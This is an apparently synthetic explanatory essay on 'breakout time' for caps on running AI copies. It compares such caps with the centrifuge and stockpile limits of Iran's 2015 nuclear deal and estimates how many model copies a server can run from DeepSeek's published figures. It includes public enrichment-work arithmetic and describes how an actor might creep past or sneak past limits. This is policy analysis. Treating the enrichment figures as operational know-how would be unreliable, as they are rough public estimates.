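# Breakout time for caps on AI copies when hardware sits idle

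## Caps on AI copies and why idle chips matter

A cap on AI copies is a rule that limits how many instances of an AI model a company, state or other actor may run at once. Writers on machine minds have discussed limits on copying since the 1990s, mostly because software can multiply far faster than people. Such a cap is vulnerable because the actor may own many more chips than the permitted copies need, and can put the spare ones to work the day it decides to break the rule. The cap's usefulness then depends on how long that takes and how soon anyone else would notice and act.

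### Copies, weights and chips

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing its weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training is the expensive part, and for a leading model it occupies thousands of AI chips (processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic) for weeks or months. Running the trained model to do work is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. An actor that wants more copies can therefore load the same file onto more chips without training again.

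A running copy is one instance of a model working on its own task at a given moment. Many running copies can share one set of loaded weights, so a server with the weights already in memory can often start another copy without loading them again. Each extra copy needs only some memory for its own work in progress.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered how copying would affect population growth among brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. He called them "uploads" and later "ems". A copied emulation needs no childhood or professional training, so it can start work at once. He argued that the number of copies is limited by who will pay for them, who will try to stop them, and how fast factories can make the hardware. Hanson assumed that human-level AI would be harder to build than emulations, but his point about copying applies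 to any worker that is a file.

One copy of an AI is hard to define. The law article *How to Count AIs* notes that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often already an ensemble of instances based on several models. Counting copies also ignores how fast each one runs. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book forecasting a society of emulations ("ems"), the hardware needed to run an em is roughly proportional to how fast it thinks, so one fast em can use as much hardware as a thousand slow ones. Hanson concludes that "one em one vote" would work badly and that weighting votes by speed would take intrusive monitoring, and a cap that counts copies has the same problems.

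Suppose an actor owns 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each, or 8,000 chips in total, and each server can run 100 copies of the actor's best model. (The actual number depends on the model, the chips and the kind of work.) The actor could then run 100,000 copies. If a count cap, which limits how many copies may run at once, allows only 10,000, those copies fit on 100 servers. The other 900 servers have room for 90,000 more.

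This room for 90,000 more copies is the actor's spare capacity, whatever the other 900 servers are doing. Those servers may be idle hardware, meaning chips that do no work, whether switched on, switched off or in storage. They may also be training a new model or running a different one. If the actor instead spreads its 10,000 copies across all 1,000 servers, ten to each, no server is idle but the spare capacity is still 90,000 copies. The actor then has less to do before using it, because every server already has the weights in memory.

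### Why anyone would cap copies

The longest-running worry is that copying will lower wages. Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who is an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she accepts if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy can even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan. Unless somebody prevents it, she keeps making copies until wages fall to the lowest level she will accept. A few emulations who reason as she does are enough to lower the wages of every contract lawyer, including the human ones.

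*The Age of Em* estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans supply emulations that compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. This assumes that the emulations have not organised to avoid competing with each other, according to a passage from the book reprinted in Econlib's 2016 review. A legal cap on copies would also limit that competition.

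Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI workers in general. If workers multiply while railways and other physical capital do not, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall. Computing power is easier to expand, since the world's supply doubles every few years.

Other reasons to cap AI copies concern public finances and elections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, expected that a population of freely copying emulations could double in days or less. Any state that guaranteed them all a minimum income would go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue for limits with a thought experiment in which people can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict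 this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. If people could also duplicate themselves as adults, constitutions would have to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that rules acceptable for humans with such powers might also be acceptable for digital minds.

Some of the concern is for the copies themselves. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of claims offered "very tentatively", proposes that regulation of AI reproduction has to prevent the creation of minds without adequately good lives, because a profit-seeking firm may lack a parent's sympathies. It adds that during some phases of the transition to advanced AI, society might need to closely watch misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers did not intend,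 and AIs with criminal aims.

For today's models, the wage and security arguments carry over most directly, since neither depends on the copies being conscious or having a vote. How quickly a breach does harm depends on what the cap protects. Hanson noted that a labour market takes time to absorb new workers, so a cap that protects wages could survive a breach of a week or two. A breach that short would still defeat a cap that protects an election, because the extra voters need to exist only on polling day. The breach that a cap on AI labour for weapons research or cyberattacks could survive would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much work the project takes.

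### Doubts about limits

Hanson thinks that forbidding copies is a mistake. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would develop emulations anyway, and a ban would only postpone the change. Even under a world government, people might copy in secret and use cryptography to hide it. He also argues that delay would make the eventual transition more sudden and give the first movers a larger lead, because computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Since copying should raise total wealth, he would rather governments tax copies and give the proceeds to those who lose out.

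The tax is gentler, but it has the same enforcement problem. A tax collector needs the same count of copies as an inspector, and an actor that can hide copies from one can hide them from the other. Twenty-two years later, in *The Age of Em*, Hanson raises a similar concern about regulation. He writes that strong global coordination could limit copying, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

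Bostrom fears that competition among fast-copying minds could eventually eliminate everything people value, and he thinks social control over reproduction may be the only remedy. But a single state that restrained itself would lose ground to rivals that did not. Only what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could make the restraint last, and he concedes that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. In *ems evolve* (2017), Bayesian Investor rejects the evolutionary fear and complains that people sometimes seem to use it as an excuse for opposing a world of emulations.

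Another objection to caps is that they restrict liberty. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that restrictions on the reproduction of digital minds would infringe principles of reproductive freedom if applied to humans. How strong this objection is depends on whether the copies have moral status. If they have none, a cap restricts only the owner of the chips.

Count caps also create an economic incentive to run forbidden copies on idle chips. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes an account of serfdom in which European lords lost interest in owning peasants once free labour became cheap, while in Russia the opening of new land made labour scarce and gave landowners a reason to tie peasants down. *The Age of Em* applies the same logic to emulations, whose low wages remove most of the profit from enslaving them. A count cap has the opposite effect. It deliberately makes copies scarce,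 so each copy is worth more than the hardware it runs on, and anyone willing to cheat can profit by running extra copies on the actor's unused servers.

### What the law restricts now

As of December 2026, no known law or treaty in force caps the number of running AI copies. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, adopted on May 17, 2024, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to THE Journal's *First Global Treaty to Regulate AI Signed* (2024). American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision-making, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. With that many statutes, an obscure cap could exist, but it would be an outlier.

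The closest proposals target hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no legal force, but would let only member states own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Bostrom and Shulman, who are concerned about what happens inside computers, similarly argue that society needs to be able to govern any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned machines. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime it found and then delete its memory of everything else.

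### The argument from breakout time

Breakout time is how long it takes, after deciding to break a limit, to reach the outcome the limit is meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least one year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

Applied to AI copies, the idea supports an argument that a count cap is the wrong kind of limit. It has six steps:

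1. Copying is cheap for anyone who has a model's weights and the chips to run it.
2. A count cap leaves capable chips unused or on other work.
3. The actor can switch those chips to running copies faster than others can detect the breach and respond.
4. So an actor can easily reverse its compliance with a count cap.
5. Only the stock of hardware changes slowly.
6. So enforceable limits must target the stock.

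Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman all accept the first step, but only if there is hardware to run the copies on. Shulman and Bostrom say that software reproduces quickly and exactly "provided computer hardware is available", and Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes copying onto blank hardware. Their forecasts of explosive growth are largely about how fast an economy can build machines, whereas in the worked example the machines already exist.

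Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 takes a little over three doublings of computing power. *The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles every few weeks, a figure based partly on how long factories need to duplicate their own mass. At three weeks per doubling, an actor without spare chips would need about ten weeks to build enough hardware. If computing power doubles every two years, which is closer to the present rate, the same growth takes between six and seven years. An actor with 900 spare servers already has the hardware and doesn't need to build more.

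The example assumes the second step, but in real life there would have to be a reason for it. An actor that expected to stay under the cap permanently would not buy 900 servers just to leave them idle. It might have bought the chips before the cap existed, or use them for work the cap doesn't cover. It might also hold them to keep the option of breaking out, and these three cases could look much the same from outside.

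The argument depends mostly on step 3, which compares the breakout time with the detection time plus the response time. The detection time runs from the start of the breach until others know of it with confidence, and the response time runs from then until some action stops or offsets the breach. Even if copies are easy to make, this step could fail because switching the chips over is slow or because the extra copies need months of work before they produce anything dangerous.

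Step 5 is the most open to objection, because of the word "only". Electricity supply and data-centre buildings also change slowly, and a rule could restrict those. One actor's supply of chips can grow faster than world production suggests, because the actor can buy or rent chips that others already have. The last step also depends on an unstated premise, that a limit is enforceable only if the thing it restricts changes more slowly than others can detect and respond.

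A stock limit, which restricts how many AI chips an actor may hold whether or not they are in use, would also have a drawback. To hold the actor to the same 10,000 copies, the limit would have to be 100 servers, or 800 chips. The actor would lose the other 7,200 chips and whatever lawful work it was using them for.

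## How breakout time was calculated for Iran's uranium enrichment

American officials' main measure for the 2015 nuclear deal was Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The calculation is a single division, and idle centrifuges affect the result as much as running ones.

### Enrichment, work and the significant quantity

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many in groups called cascades. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent and weapons use about 90 per cent, according to the Congressional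 Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. The unit reflects both the amount of uranium and how much its concentration of uranium-235 changes, so analysts can add up the output of different machines. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, puts the output of the country's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, at about 0.8 units a year and assumes 6.6 for the newer IR-6.

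Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done in the early stages, so a country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done much of it. Ignoring losses, one kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 29 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, 5 kg at 20 per cent, or less than 2 kg at 60 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

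The target is the "significant quantity", a threshold set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common description of it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount at which a bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also uses the threshold to decide how often to inspect, so that a state can't divert that much between visits. Moore points out that halving the threshold for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, which the agency would struggle to pay for. The threshold therefore depends partly on budgets and politics.

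### The formula and Heinonen's numbers

The formula is:

Breakout time = work required ÷ (number of machines × work each machine does per year)

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated Iran's breakout time in a 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching natural uranium to one significant quantity at weapons grade takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, and he assumed each did one unit a year, as the latest version did. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

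Iran also had nearly 9,000 more IR-1s that were not in operation. Turning them on would double the rate of work and halve the time. Separately, Iran had several tonnes of uranium hexafluoride already enriched to 3.5 per cent, and starting from that would cut the work by more than half. Heinonen's four results are:

| Starting material | 9,000 running machines | Running and idle machines, about 18,000 |
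|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Six to seven months | About three months |
| Uranium at 3.5 per cent | About three months | Four to six weeks |

Switching on the idle machines or using the stored uranium would, on its own, reduce the breakout time to about three months. An inspector who counted only running centrifuges and assumed they would start from natural uranium would estimate more than six months, when the true figure was closer to one month.

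Breakout time also depends on the type of centrifuge. Iran had installed about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, which Heinonen rated at five units a year each. They were about a twentieth of all the machines but could do more than a fifth of the work. A limit on the number of centrifuges alone would not have accounted for this difference, much as a cap on the number of AI copies does not account for how fast each copy runs.

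### How the 2015 deal reached one year

During the talks, press reports suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges running. Heinonen calculated that this would give a breakout time of only about nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight months if Iran also kept 500 kg of low-enriched material. The final deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), set stricter limits on both centrifuges and stockpile. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years, and limited its stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. Iran had to sell or dilute any excess.

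A rough calculation with the figures already given comes close to the official result. At 0.8 units each, 5,060 machines do about 4,050 units of work a year, so 5,000 units would take almost fifteen months. The permitted stockpile of 300 kg shortens this. A bomb needs roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to an early 2015 critique of the talks from FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, so the stockpile is enough for about three-tenths of a bomb. Heinonen's times imply that this portion needs a little under half the usual work. That reduces the total to about 4,200 units, which would take just over a year. If each machine does one unit a year instead of 0.8, the breakout time falls to about ten months.

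This margin depended on what happened to the surplus centrifuges. If the deal had limited Iran to 5,060 running centrifuges but left the other 13,000 or so connected, Iran could have switched them on during a breakout, and the time from natural uranium would have been three or four months. The deal avoided this by limiting *installed* capacity at the Natanz plant. Paragraph 29 of its first annex required Iran to remove all excess centrifuges there and store them in a separate hall under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran also had to remove pipework, valves and the frequency inverters that control the centrifuges' speed. At Fordow, an underground plant, Iran removed the electrical cabling from one wing, along with the blocks on which the centrifuges had stood. At a pilot plant, Iran agreed to disable one cascade by taking out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

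Under the deal (the JCPOA), Iran could use the stored centrifuges only to replace broken ones of the same type, and only after inspectors had confirmed the failure. The seals on the store would signal the IAEA directly if anyone tried to breach them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. By January 2016 Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

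Iran still owned the centrifuges. The deal set a firm limit on its stock of enriched uranium, but for the machines it relied on reinstallation being slow and raising an alarm. Before the terms were final, FPRI had argued that storing the surplus centrifuges was too weak a measure and that Iran should dismantle them. North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could find no way to disable centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. If Iran had reinstalled everything after six months, the rough calculation above would give a breakout time of about eight months instead of twelve, which is a serious loss but still much better than if the machines had stayed connected.

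During the talks Iran also proposed a cap on its centrifuges' total output, which it would meet by spinning them more slowly. This proposal is the closest nuclear equivalent of a cap on running AI copies, because every machine would have stayed in place and only its use would have changed. Several arms-control groups endorsed an output cap, but critics pointed out that Iran could speed the centrifuges up again almost at once. American officials proposed restricting the supply of gas to the centrifuges instead. FPRI doubted that this would work either, since Iran might quickly increase its gas production.

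### Creep-out and sneak-out

The twelve-month figure assumes an open dash at known sites. A state might prefer a creep-out, in which it slowly exceeds a limit in steps too small to provoke a response. Heinonen saw a creep-out under the interim agreement of November 2013, which should have kept Iran's stock of 3.5 per cent uranium hexafluoride below 7.5 tonnes, but no IAEA report over the following months showed it below that level.

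A state can creep past some limits more easily than others. Iran's permitted centrifuges kept producing low-enriched uranium, so Iran had to keep shipping it out or diluting it to stay under the stockpile limit. FPRI warned that Iran could break this limit by letting the uranium accumulate and blaming a fault at the conversion plant. To exceed a limit on centrifuges, Iran would have to install more, which would be hard to pass off as an accident.

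A sneak-out uses secret sites. US intelligence agencies considered this the more likely route to an Iranian bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The state could also combine known and secret sites, for example by making low-enriched uranium openly and finishing it in a small hidden plant. Iran Watch estimates that 3,000 centrifuges would fit in the area of two professional ice-hockey rinks.

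The deal's main defence against a sneak-out was to watch the supply chain. Inspectors would monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret plant would have needed secret sources of both. This works only if inspectors begin with an accurate count, so Heinonen wanted the IAEA to establish how many centrifuges Iran had and where they were. Otherwise, machines made before the monitoring began could go uncounted.

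### From a year to less than a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

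Iran had added faster centrifuges, but the bigger change was its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran Watch calculated the enrichment work needed for five weapons, assuming 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium for each. Starting from natural uranium takes about 19,500 units of enrichment work, starting from 5 per cent material takes about 6,000, and starting from 60 per cent material takes only 560, because about 97 per cent of the work is already done. A hidden plant with 3,132 advanced centrifuges would need sixteen months starting from natural uranium, five months from 5 per cent material and about two weeks from 60 per cent material. These times exclude building the plant and installing the centrifuges.

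Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Just before the strikes, Iran had nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges installed but not running. Some may have survived because, as Iran Watch notes, idle centrifuges were less vulnerable than spinning ones to vibration and sudden loss of power. The IAEA has been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran secretly made extra advanced centrifuges equal to 10 per cent of those it installed at declared sites between then and May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 spares.

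Shortly before a second US and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff warned that Iran was about one week from having enough material for a bomb (The Washington Times, 2026). That could be true only if Iran had access to its 60 per cent uranium and enough working centrifuges, and the earlier strikes had put both in doubt. In March, the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that satellite images still showed no sign of enrichment in August. It also cites an Arms Control Association estimate that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb within weeks using about 100 advanced centrifuges and the surviving stockpile.

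Inspectors have not been able to settle the matter. In June 2026, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA's director general said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors on November 19, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that holding his country responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

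The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of 60 per cent enriched uranium at 440.9 kg. The agency can't confirm where the stockpile is now, and it has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the June 2025 bombing. It doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The breakout formula is still valid, but outsiders no longer have reliable numbers for the centrifuges or the starting material.

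### Criticisms of breakout estimates

The most common complaint is that the estimate covers only the time to produce the material, not the time to build a weapon. Iran would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal, shape a core, build the explosive system around it and fit the device to a missile. When the 2015 talks ended, US intelligence judged that these steps would take about a year and could run alongside enrichment, so the estimates for the material and for a weapon were both about one year. By 2022 the estimate for the material had fallen to about a week, while a State Department official still gave about a year for a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. A politician who quoted only the estimate for the material could make the danger seem far more immediate than it was.

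One bomb is also an odd target, because Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon and a test would use up the only one it had. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, and FPRI, which opposed it, both made this point. The Arms Control Association concluded that a state that wanted several bombs would need longer and run a greater risk of discovery. FPRI thought the Obama administration was exaggerating how close Iran was to a bomb in order to justify a weaker deal.

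Analysts can also reach different answers from nearly the same facts. FPRI cites a calculation in which 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium give Iran a one-year breakout time, while Heinonen got seven to eight months from 6,500 machines and the same stockpile. The extra 500 machines account for only a small part of the gap. Assumptions about each centrifuge's output, how many will break and how quickly Iran can rearrange its cascades can change the result by months, and officials seldom state the assumptions behind their estimates.

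Breakout time doesn't measure intent. Between 2019 and 2020, Iran's estimated breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six, but the Arms Control Association found no sign that Iran's leaders had moved closer to deciding on a bomb. Iran announced its breaches in advance and said it would reverse them in return for sanctions relief.

Officials who had worked on the deal defended the estimate on narrower grounds. One told the Congressional Research Service that it was a useful way to quantify American goals in the negotiations and also helped sell the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the one-year goal was supposed to leave enough time for an international response. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about intent, since governments need time to respond whatever Iran's reasons are, but a weaker one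 to the complaint about secret sites, because governments can't respond to a secret plant until somebody finds it.

FPRI questioned whether a year of breakout time adds much, because bombing the enrichment plants would take a few weeks at most and talks would be unlikely to change the mind of a government already racing for a weapon. But a year gives inspectors time to rule out a false alarm and lets governments try sanctions before they resort to force.

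### Applying the method to AI copies

Most of the quantities in the Iranian calculation have a rough counterpart for AI:

| Uranium enrichment | AI copies |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The amount of AI work that produces the result the cap should prevent |
| Separative work unit | Copy-year, the work of one copy running without pause for a year |
| Running centrifuges | Servers running permitted copies |
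| Idle centrifuges | Servers with room for more copies |
| Yearly output per centrifuge | Copies per server |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Model weights, and work that permitted copies have already finished |
| Creep-out | Adding copies a few at a time beyond the cap |
| Sneak-out | Running copies on undeclared servers |

Suppose the actor with 1,000 servers and a cap of 10,000 copies has a dangerous project that needs 10,000 copy-years of work. The project takes a year at the cap, but only a little over five weeks with all 100,000 copies its servers can run. The actor's spare capacity multiplies its rate of work by ten, whereas Iran's idle machines could only double Iran's rate.

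The actor in this example could also finish the project within a year without breaking the cap. Iran's permitted centrifuges ran for years under the deal, but the 300 kg stockpile limit stopped their output from accumulating towards a bomb. An AI developer can't dilute finished research or sell it abroad, as Iran could with surplus uranium. A cap on the number of copies therefore slows such a project but doesn't prevent it, unless another rule restricts what the permitted copies may work on.

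Enrichment work can also be divided among machines. Goldston (2026) calculates in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges could turn 60 per cent uranium into enough material for one weapon every 25 days, and that more cascades would shorten this in proportion. Ten times as many AI copies, however, may not finish a project ten times sooner, because some steps have to wait for the results of others or for physical experiments. There is also no agreed figure for how many copy-years a cyberweapon or a pathogen design would take, whereas the IAEA has a working figure for how much uranium a bomb needs.

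Model weights, like enriched uranium, store work that has already been done. Running copies of a model leaves its weights intact, though, whereas enriching a batch of uranium further uses it up.

The comparison is weakest for the act of breaking out. Even with every centrifuge running, Iran would have needed months of enrichment work to turn natural uranium into bomb material. Copying an AI model requires no comparable work. If the copies do harm merely by existing, as extra voters would on polling day, the work required in the formula is close to zero and the breakout time is the time needed to start them. If the copies have to complete a project first, the breakout time is the length of the project, which the formula gives, plus the start-up time. Starting stored centrifuges could have taken Iran up to six months, because it would have had to reconnect pipes, cables and pumps. An idle server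 in a working data centre already has its power, cooling and network connections.

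## Working out how many copies a stock of chips can run

The worked example assumes that an eight-chip server can run 100 copies. To check such a figure, an analyst has to choose a unit to count in and calculate how many copies one server can handle. The analyst then counts the servers that could run copies and subtracts the number the cap allows.

### Choosing a unit

An inspector could count AI copies by the sets of weights loaded on an actor's chips, the tasks in progress at one moment, or the tokens (words or parts of words) the chips produce in a day. The choice can change the result by a factor of thousands.

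In March 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published statistics for 24 hours of its online service. It ran two models of the same design, V3 and R1, on an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Groups of four servers processed users' inputs, groups of 18 produced the replies, and each group shared one set of weights. The service produced 168 billion tokens that day, or about 1.94 million a second, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. Dividing 1.94 million by 21, the middle of that range, gives about 93,000 replies in progress on average.

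Another approach is to convert tokens into human workers, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* does this in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million to match a working day. Applied to DeepSeek's service, these conversions give very different workforces:

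| Unit | DeepSeek's service on an average of 227 servers |
|---|---|
| Sets of loaded weights | About 30 |
| Tasks in progress | About 93,000 |
| Tokens produced | 168 billion a day |
| Workers, at 240,000 tokens a day | 700,000 |
| Workers, at 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 21,000 to 210,000 |

Forecasters have also used different units. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson on running 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel, and Leopold Aschenbrenner on perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". Comparing these numbers requires knowing how much work a copy of GPT-5 does relative to a human-equivalent.

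A cap on the number of sets of weights would be very easy to get around. One of DeepSeek's 18-server groups could produce about 13,000 replies at once from a single set, so an actor allowed ten sets could run more than 100,000 tasks at the same time.

Counting tasks is better, but it leaves out speed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, though it gives up some depth of reasoning, according to Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026). One copy of it generates as much text as 50 copies running at 20 tokens a second. Hardware limits how fast each copy can run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the kind of network that links ordinary servers would limit each reply to 67 tokens a second. The faster links inside Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200.

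The most useful unit for breakout calculations is a task in progress at a stated speed. At 20 tokens a second, one copy-year is about 630 million tokens, so a project that needs 10,000 copy-years needs 6.3 trillion tokens. If 10,000 copies ran at 60 tokens a second, they would finish it in four months without exceeding a cap of 10,000 copies.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, are harder to count because one agent can start several sub-agents and wait for their results. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that counts an agent and its sub-agents as one session. In the recorded coding work on which the benchmark is based, 44 per cent of sessions had at least one sub-agent, and those sessions had a median of four, according to vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models. Each sub-agent is a running copy with its own task, so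 an actor that reported only its sessions would undercount its copies.

### The limits of memory and speed

Besides the shared weights, a server has to hold each copy's working memory, which engineers call the KV cache. It stores the results of processing the copy's context, which is all the text the copy has to take into account, and it grows with every token of that text. The number of copies that fit is:

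Copies that fit in memory = (memory capacity − size of weights) ÷ working memory per copy

The server also has to produce tokens fast enough for all of them:

Copies that speed allows = server output per second ÷ output each copy needs per second

The lower of the two results is the number of copies the server can run.

Running many copies together is efficient because the chips can load the model's weights from memory into their processors once and use them to produce a token for every copy. They must also load each copy's own working memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long this takes on a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). With contexts of about 8,500 tokens, loading the data to produce 1,000 tokens from each copy takes 868 milliseconds for the weights, plus half a millisecond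 per copy. Loading the data for 870 copies therefore takes only about 50 per cent longer than for one. Beyond roughly 870 copies, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and further copies slow the others down without adding to total output.

DeepSeek published enough detail to test both formulas. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, which occupy 671 GB at one byte each. An H800 chip has 80 GB of memory, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), so an eight-chip server has 640 GB and can't hold the model. The calculation has to start with the group of 18 servers, which has 11,520 GB. Subtracting one set of weights leaves about 10,850 GB.

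Zhao and colleagues put V3's working memory at about 70 KB per token. The average context in DeepSeek's service was 4,989 tokens, so each copy needed about 0.35 GB of working memory. The group had room for about 31,000 copies, or 1,700 per server. The real number was lower because DeepSeek duplicated parts of the model across the group's chips. But even if weights and other overheads had taken half the memory, each server would have had room for about 900 copies.

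Speed was the tighter limit. Each server in the 18-server groups produced about 14,800 tokens a second, enough for 740 users at 20 tokens a second or about 670 at 22.

The figure of 740 leaves out the servers that processed inputs. At DeepSeek's reported rates, the day's output would have occupied 131 servers and its input about 95 more. The total, about 227, matches the average DeepSeek reported. Across all of them, output averaged only about 8,600 tokens a second per server, enough for about 410 users. An actor running DeepSeek's models for the same kind of work should therefore expect about 410 copies per server.

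Other teams' results make DeepSeek's speed believable. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip H100 server, with 2,000-token inputs. vLLM later reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip, or 17,600 for eight.

### Why agents need more room

DeepSeek's users mostly had short exchanges with the models. An agent's context keeps growing because each tool call adds its result to the context. In the coding sessions that vLLM's developers describe, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. The developers of llm-d, another system for running models, found a median of 195,000 tokens of input and 317 of output for the main agent across 219 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code.

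Long contexts quickly fill the memory. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding agents, whose inputs average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. The same memory calculation for DeepSeek-V3, again ignoring duplicated weights, gives:

| Context per copy | Working memory per copy | Copies that fit, per server |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 0.35 GB | 1,700 |
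| 27,000 tokens | 1.9 GB | 320 |
| 131,000 tokens | 9.2 GB | 65 |

The same chips could run far fewer copies of a model that needs more memory per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 52 GB, which is most of an H800's memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 GB for the same context.

Longer inputs also slow the chips, which have to move more working memory for every token. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens when inputs grow from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. That exaggerates the loss for agents, because Epoch treats every request as new text. An agent sends mostly the same text each time, and in vLLM's data the servers could reuse stored results for more than 96 per cent of it.

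Operators can also get around part of the memory limit. While an agent waits for a tool, the server can move the agent's working memory to cheaper, slower memory outside the AI chips and bring it back later. This lets a server keep more agents in progress than its chips could hold at once, though with some delay.

### Testing the figure of 100

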